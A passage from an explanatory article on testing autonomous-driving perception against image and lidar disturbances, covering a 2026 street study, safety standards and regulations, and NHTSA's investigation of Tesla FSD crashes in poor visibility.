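In *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026) extended the comparison to a public street. They applied 72 disturbances to camera images and lidar scans, first in a 128-second recording and then live in a Volkswagen Passat that drove itself past parked cars at 20 km/h. A program altered each camera image before it reached the steering network. The team started at severity 5 and tried lower levels only if the car failed.

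The table shows some of the camera results. The offline error is the mean squared difference between the steering commands for altered and unaltered images, averaged over all severities.

| Disturbance | Offline error | Result on the street |
|---|---|---|
| Snowflakes | 2.66 | Steering unstable from the start at levels 2 to 5 |
| Sun glare | 1.27 | Car ran wide in bends at levels 3 to 5 |
| Raindrops | 0.80 | Completed the route at level 5 |
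| Frosted glass blur | 0.23 | Car steered too sharply at levels 3 to 5 |
| Snow | 0.21 | Completed the route at level 5 |
| High-pass filter | 0.10 | Collision at level 5, near the end of the route |
| Gaussian noise | 0.10 | Completed the route at level 5 |

The largest offline errors led to failures, but among the smaller ones, a larger error did not reliably mean more failures. Raindrops caused more than three times the offline error of frosted glass blur but did not stop the car. Across all camera disturbances, the rank correlation between offline error and failure on the street was 0.56. For the lidar system, where the offline measure was the share of lost detections, it was 0.40.

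Lambertenghi and colleagues also report that the five worst camera cases offline and the five worst on the street had none in common. This result is weaker than it looks because the published results give only one outcome for each disturbance and severity, so many cases tie for last place and the choice of five is largely arbitrary. With a single run per case, some outcomes, such as the collision after 96% of the route, could also be due to chance.

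The lidar system is closer to a car that uses segmentation, because it has separate software for perception and planning. Thinning out the laser points reduced its detections by about a quarter offline, but the car still completed the route at every severity. One type of noise reduced detections by only 6% but led to a collision. During the drives, parked vehicles briefly disappeared from the system's output. These gaps barely change the overall share of detections, but the planner has to react to each one.

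The live street tests left out the fog and rain functions, which simulate some of the most relevant weather. A disturbance had to take less than 33 milliseconds per image to keep up with the camera, but fog took 288 milliseconds and rain took 40.

The team then retrained the steering network on artificially disturbed images and tested it with real mud and drops on the windscreen, in low sun and on a wet road. The original network completed 1 of 12 runs, and the retrained one completed all 12. Artificial disturbances therefore seem useful for training even when they predict failures poorly, but the training and test drives took place on the same street.

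These runs also show how much an artificial disturbance can differ from the real one. The original network had coped with artificial raindrops at the highest severity, but it failed all three runs with real drops. Those later runs used a longer route on other days, so the drops may not be the only reason it failed.

### Conditions on nobody's list

All the steps so far assume that the tester knows which conditions to test. The formula for the failure rate has no term for an unlisted condition, so the total leaves out failures under that condition.

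Driving data can give an idea of how much is missing. The Good–Turing estimate, a method from statistics, uses the number of things that have turned up exactly once:

P(next encounter is of a new type) ≈ types seen once / all encounters

If a fleet has recorded 2,000 difficult encounters, and 40 types of encounter occurred only once, about 2% of future encounters will be of a type the fleet hasn't recorded. This estimate holds only for the same roads and seasons, and it depends on how finely the tester divides encounters into types. It doesn't predict what the new types will be or how badly the network will handle them.

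Programs can also search for unlisted causes. Mozumder and colleagues found failures in Martian dust storms, although the available data contained no such storms. But their search won't find a condition unless the tester thinks of it or the vision-language model generates it.

### What standards and regulations ask for

ISO 21448, an international standard from 2022, deals with hazards that arise even though nothing is broken. For example, low sun can blind a camera that is working as its maker intended. The standard calls a circumstance that sets off such a hazard a triggering condition. It sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. The developer has to show that the remaining risk is acceptable in both known and unknown hazardous scenarios.

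A corruption test can show how a network responds to triggering conditions that the developer has already identified, such as fog or a dirty lens. It contributes little to finding conditions the developer has not identified, for which developers rely more on long drives in varied places and on randomly generated scenarios.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers artificial intelligence in road vehicles. Developers who follow it derive requirements for the AI component from the safety goals of the whole vehicle, check that their datasets suit those requirements, and argue from evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable. The document doesn't set a minimum mIoU or prescribe a list of corruptions. A developer who cites a result on Cityscapes-C therefore has to explain which requirement the result supports and why the score is good enough.

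United Nations regulations are more specific about behaviour on the road. Regulation No. 157, in force since 2021, covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways and similar roads without constant supervision. It requires the manufacturer to have a strategy, such as slowing down or handing control back to the driver, for conditions that shorten the sensors' range. The UN's vehicle regulation forum planned to vote in June 2026 on a much broader regulation for automated driving systems. That proposal relies on a safety case (a structured argument with evidence), audits of the manufacturer, tests on tracks and roads, and monitoring of vehicles in service. Image tests could be part of the evidence but could not replace the rest.

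### Tesla crashes in glare and dust

In the United States, carmakers certify their own vehicles, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) investigates possible defects afterwards. In October 2024, it began investigating Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) after four crashes in poor visibility. FSD is a driver assistance system that relies on cameras alone and needs constant driver supervision. In March 2026, the agency moved the investigation to a more thorough stage that covers about 3.2 million vehicles. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal, and six more incidents for analysis.

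The investigation concerns the software that should detect when camera visibility is too poor and warn the driver. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, this software did not recognise common conditions such as glare and airborne dust, or did not warn the driver until immediately before the crash. In further crashes that the agency found in Tesla's responses, FSD also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla concluded that a later update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes.

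These concerns are not a finding that the cars are defective. In October 2026, Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) described the investigation as still under way.

In July 2026, the agency sent Tesla a long list of questions. Several of them in NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) concern things that robustness benchmarks rarely report:

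- the greatest distances at which the system detects and classifies objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare
- the time between the first appearance of poor visibility, its recognition by the system and the warning to the driver
- how often the visibility software was right, missed a problem or raised a false alarm
- how many of its training and test examples show fog, glare or dust
- what the system lost in detection when Tesla reduced false braking

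A segmentation test could provide something similar to the first item by reporting the share of vehicles and pedestrians that a network misses at each distance and level of visibility. mIoU alone would not be enough to answer any of these questions.

NHTSA also asks for the miles driven each month in every driving mode, but not for the miles driven in fog or glare, which are needed to calculate a crash rate for poor visibility. Nine crashes could be many or few, depending on how far FSD drove in such conditions. The count may also be too low, since gaps in Tesla's data and labelling could have led to under-reporting, according to NHTSA.

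The case shows that robustness tests should include glare, which the standard corruption functions leave out. It also shows why a network's confidence matters, because a car can warn its driver in time only if it detects that its view has become unreliable.

The investigation shows much less about segmentation. The agency's documents don't mention it or reveal whether FSD produces a label map at all. If the system misses a lead vehicle, the camera, the network or the tracker could be at fault, and an inattentive driver may have contributed to a crash in any of these cases. Outsiders have little chance of finding out more. Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* reports that nearly all of the 55 documents on the investigation's public page are fully redacted or contain Tesla's requests for redaction.
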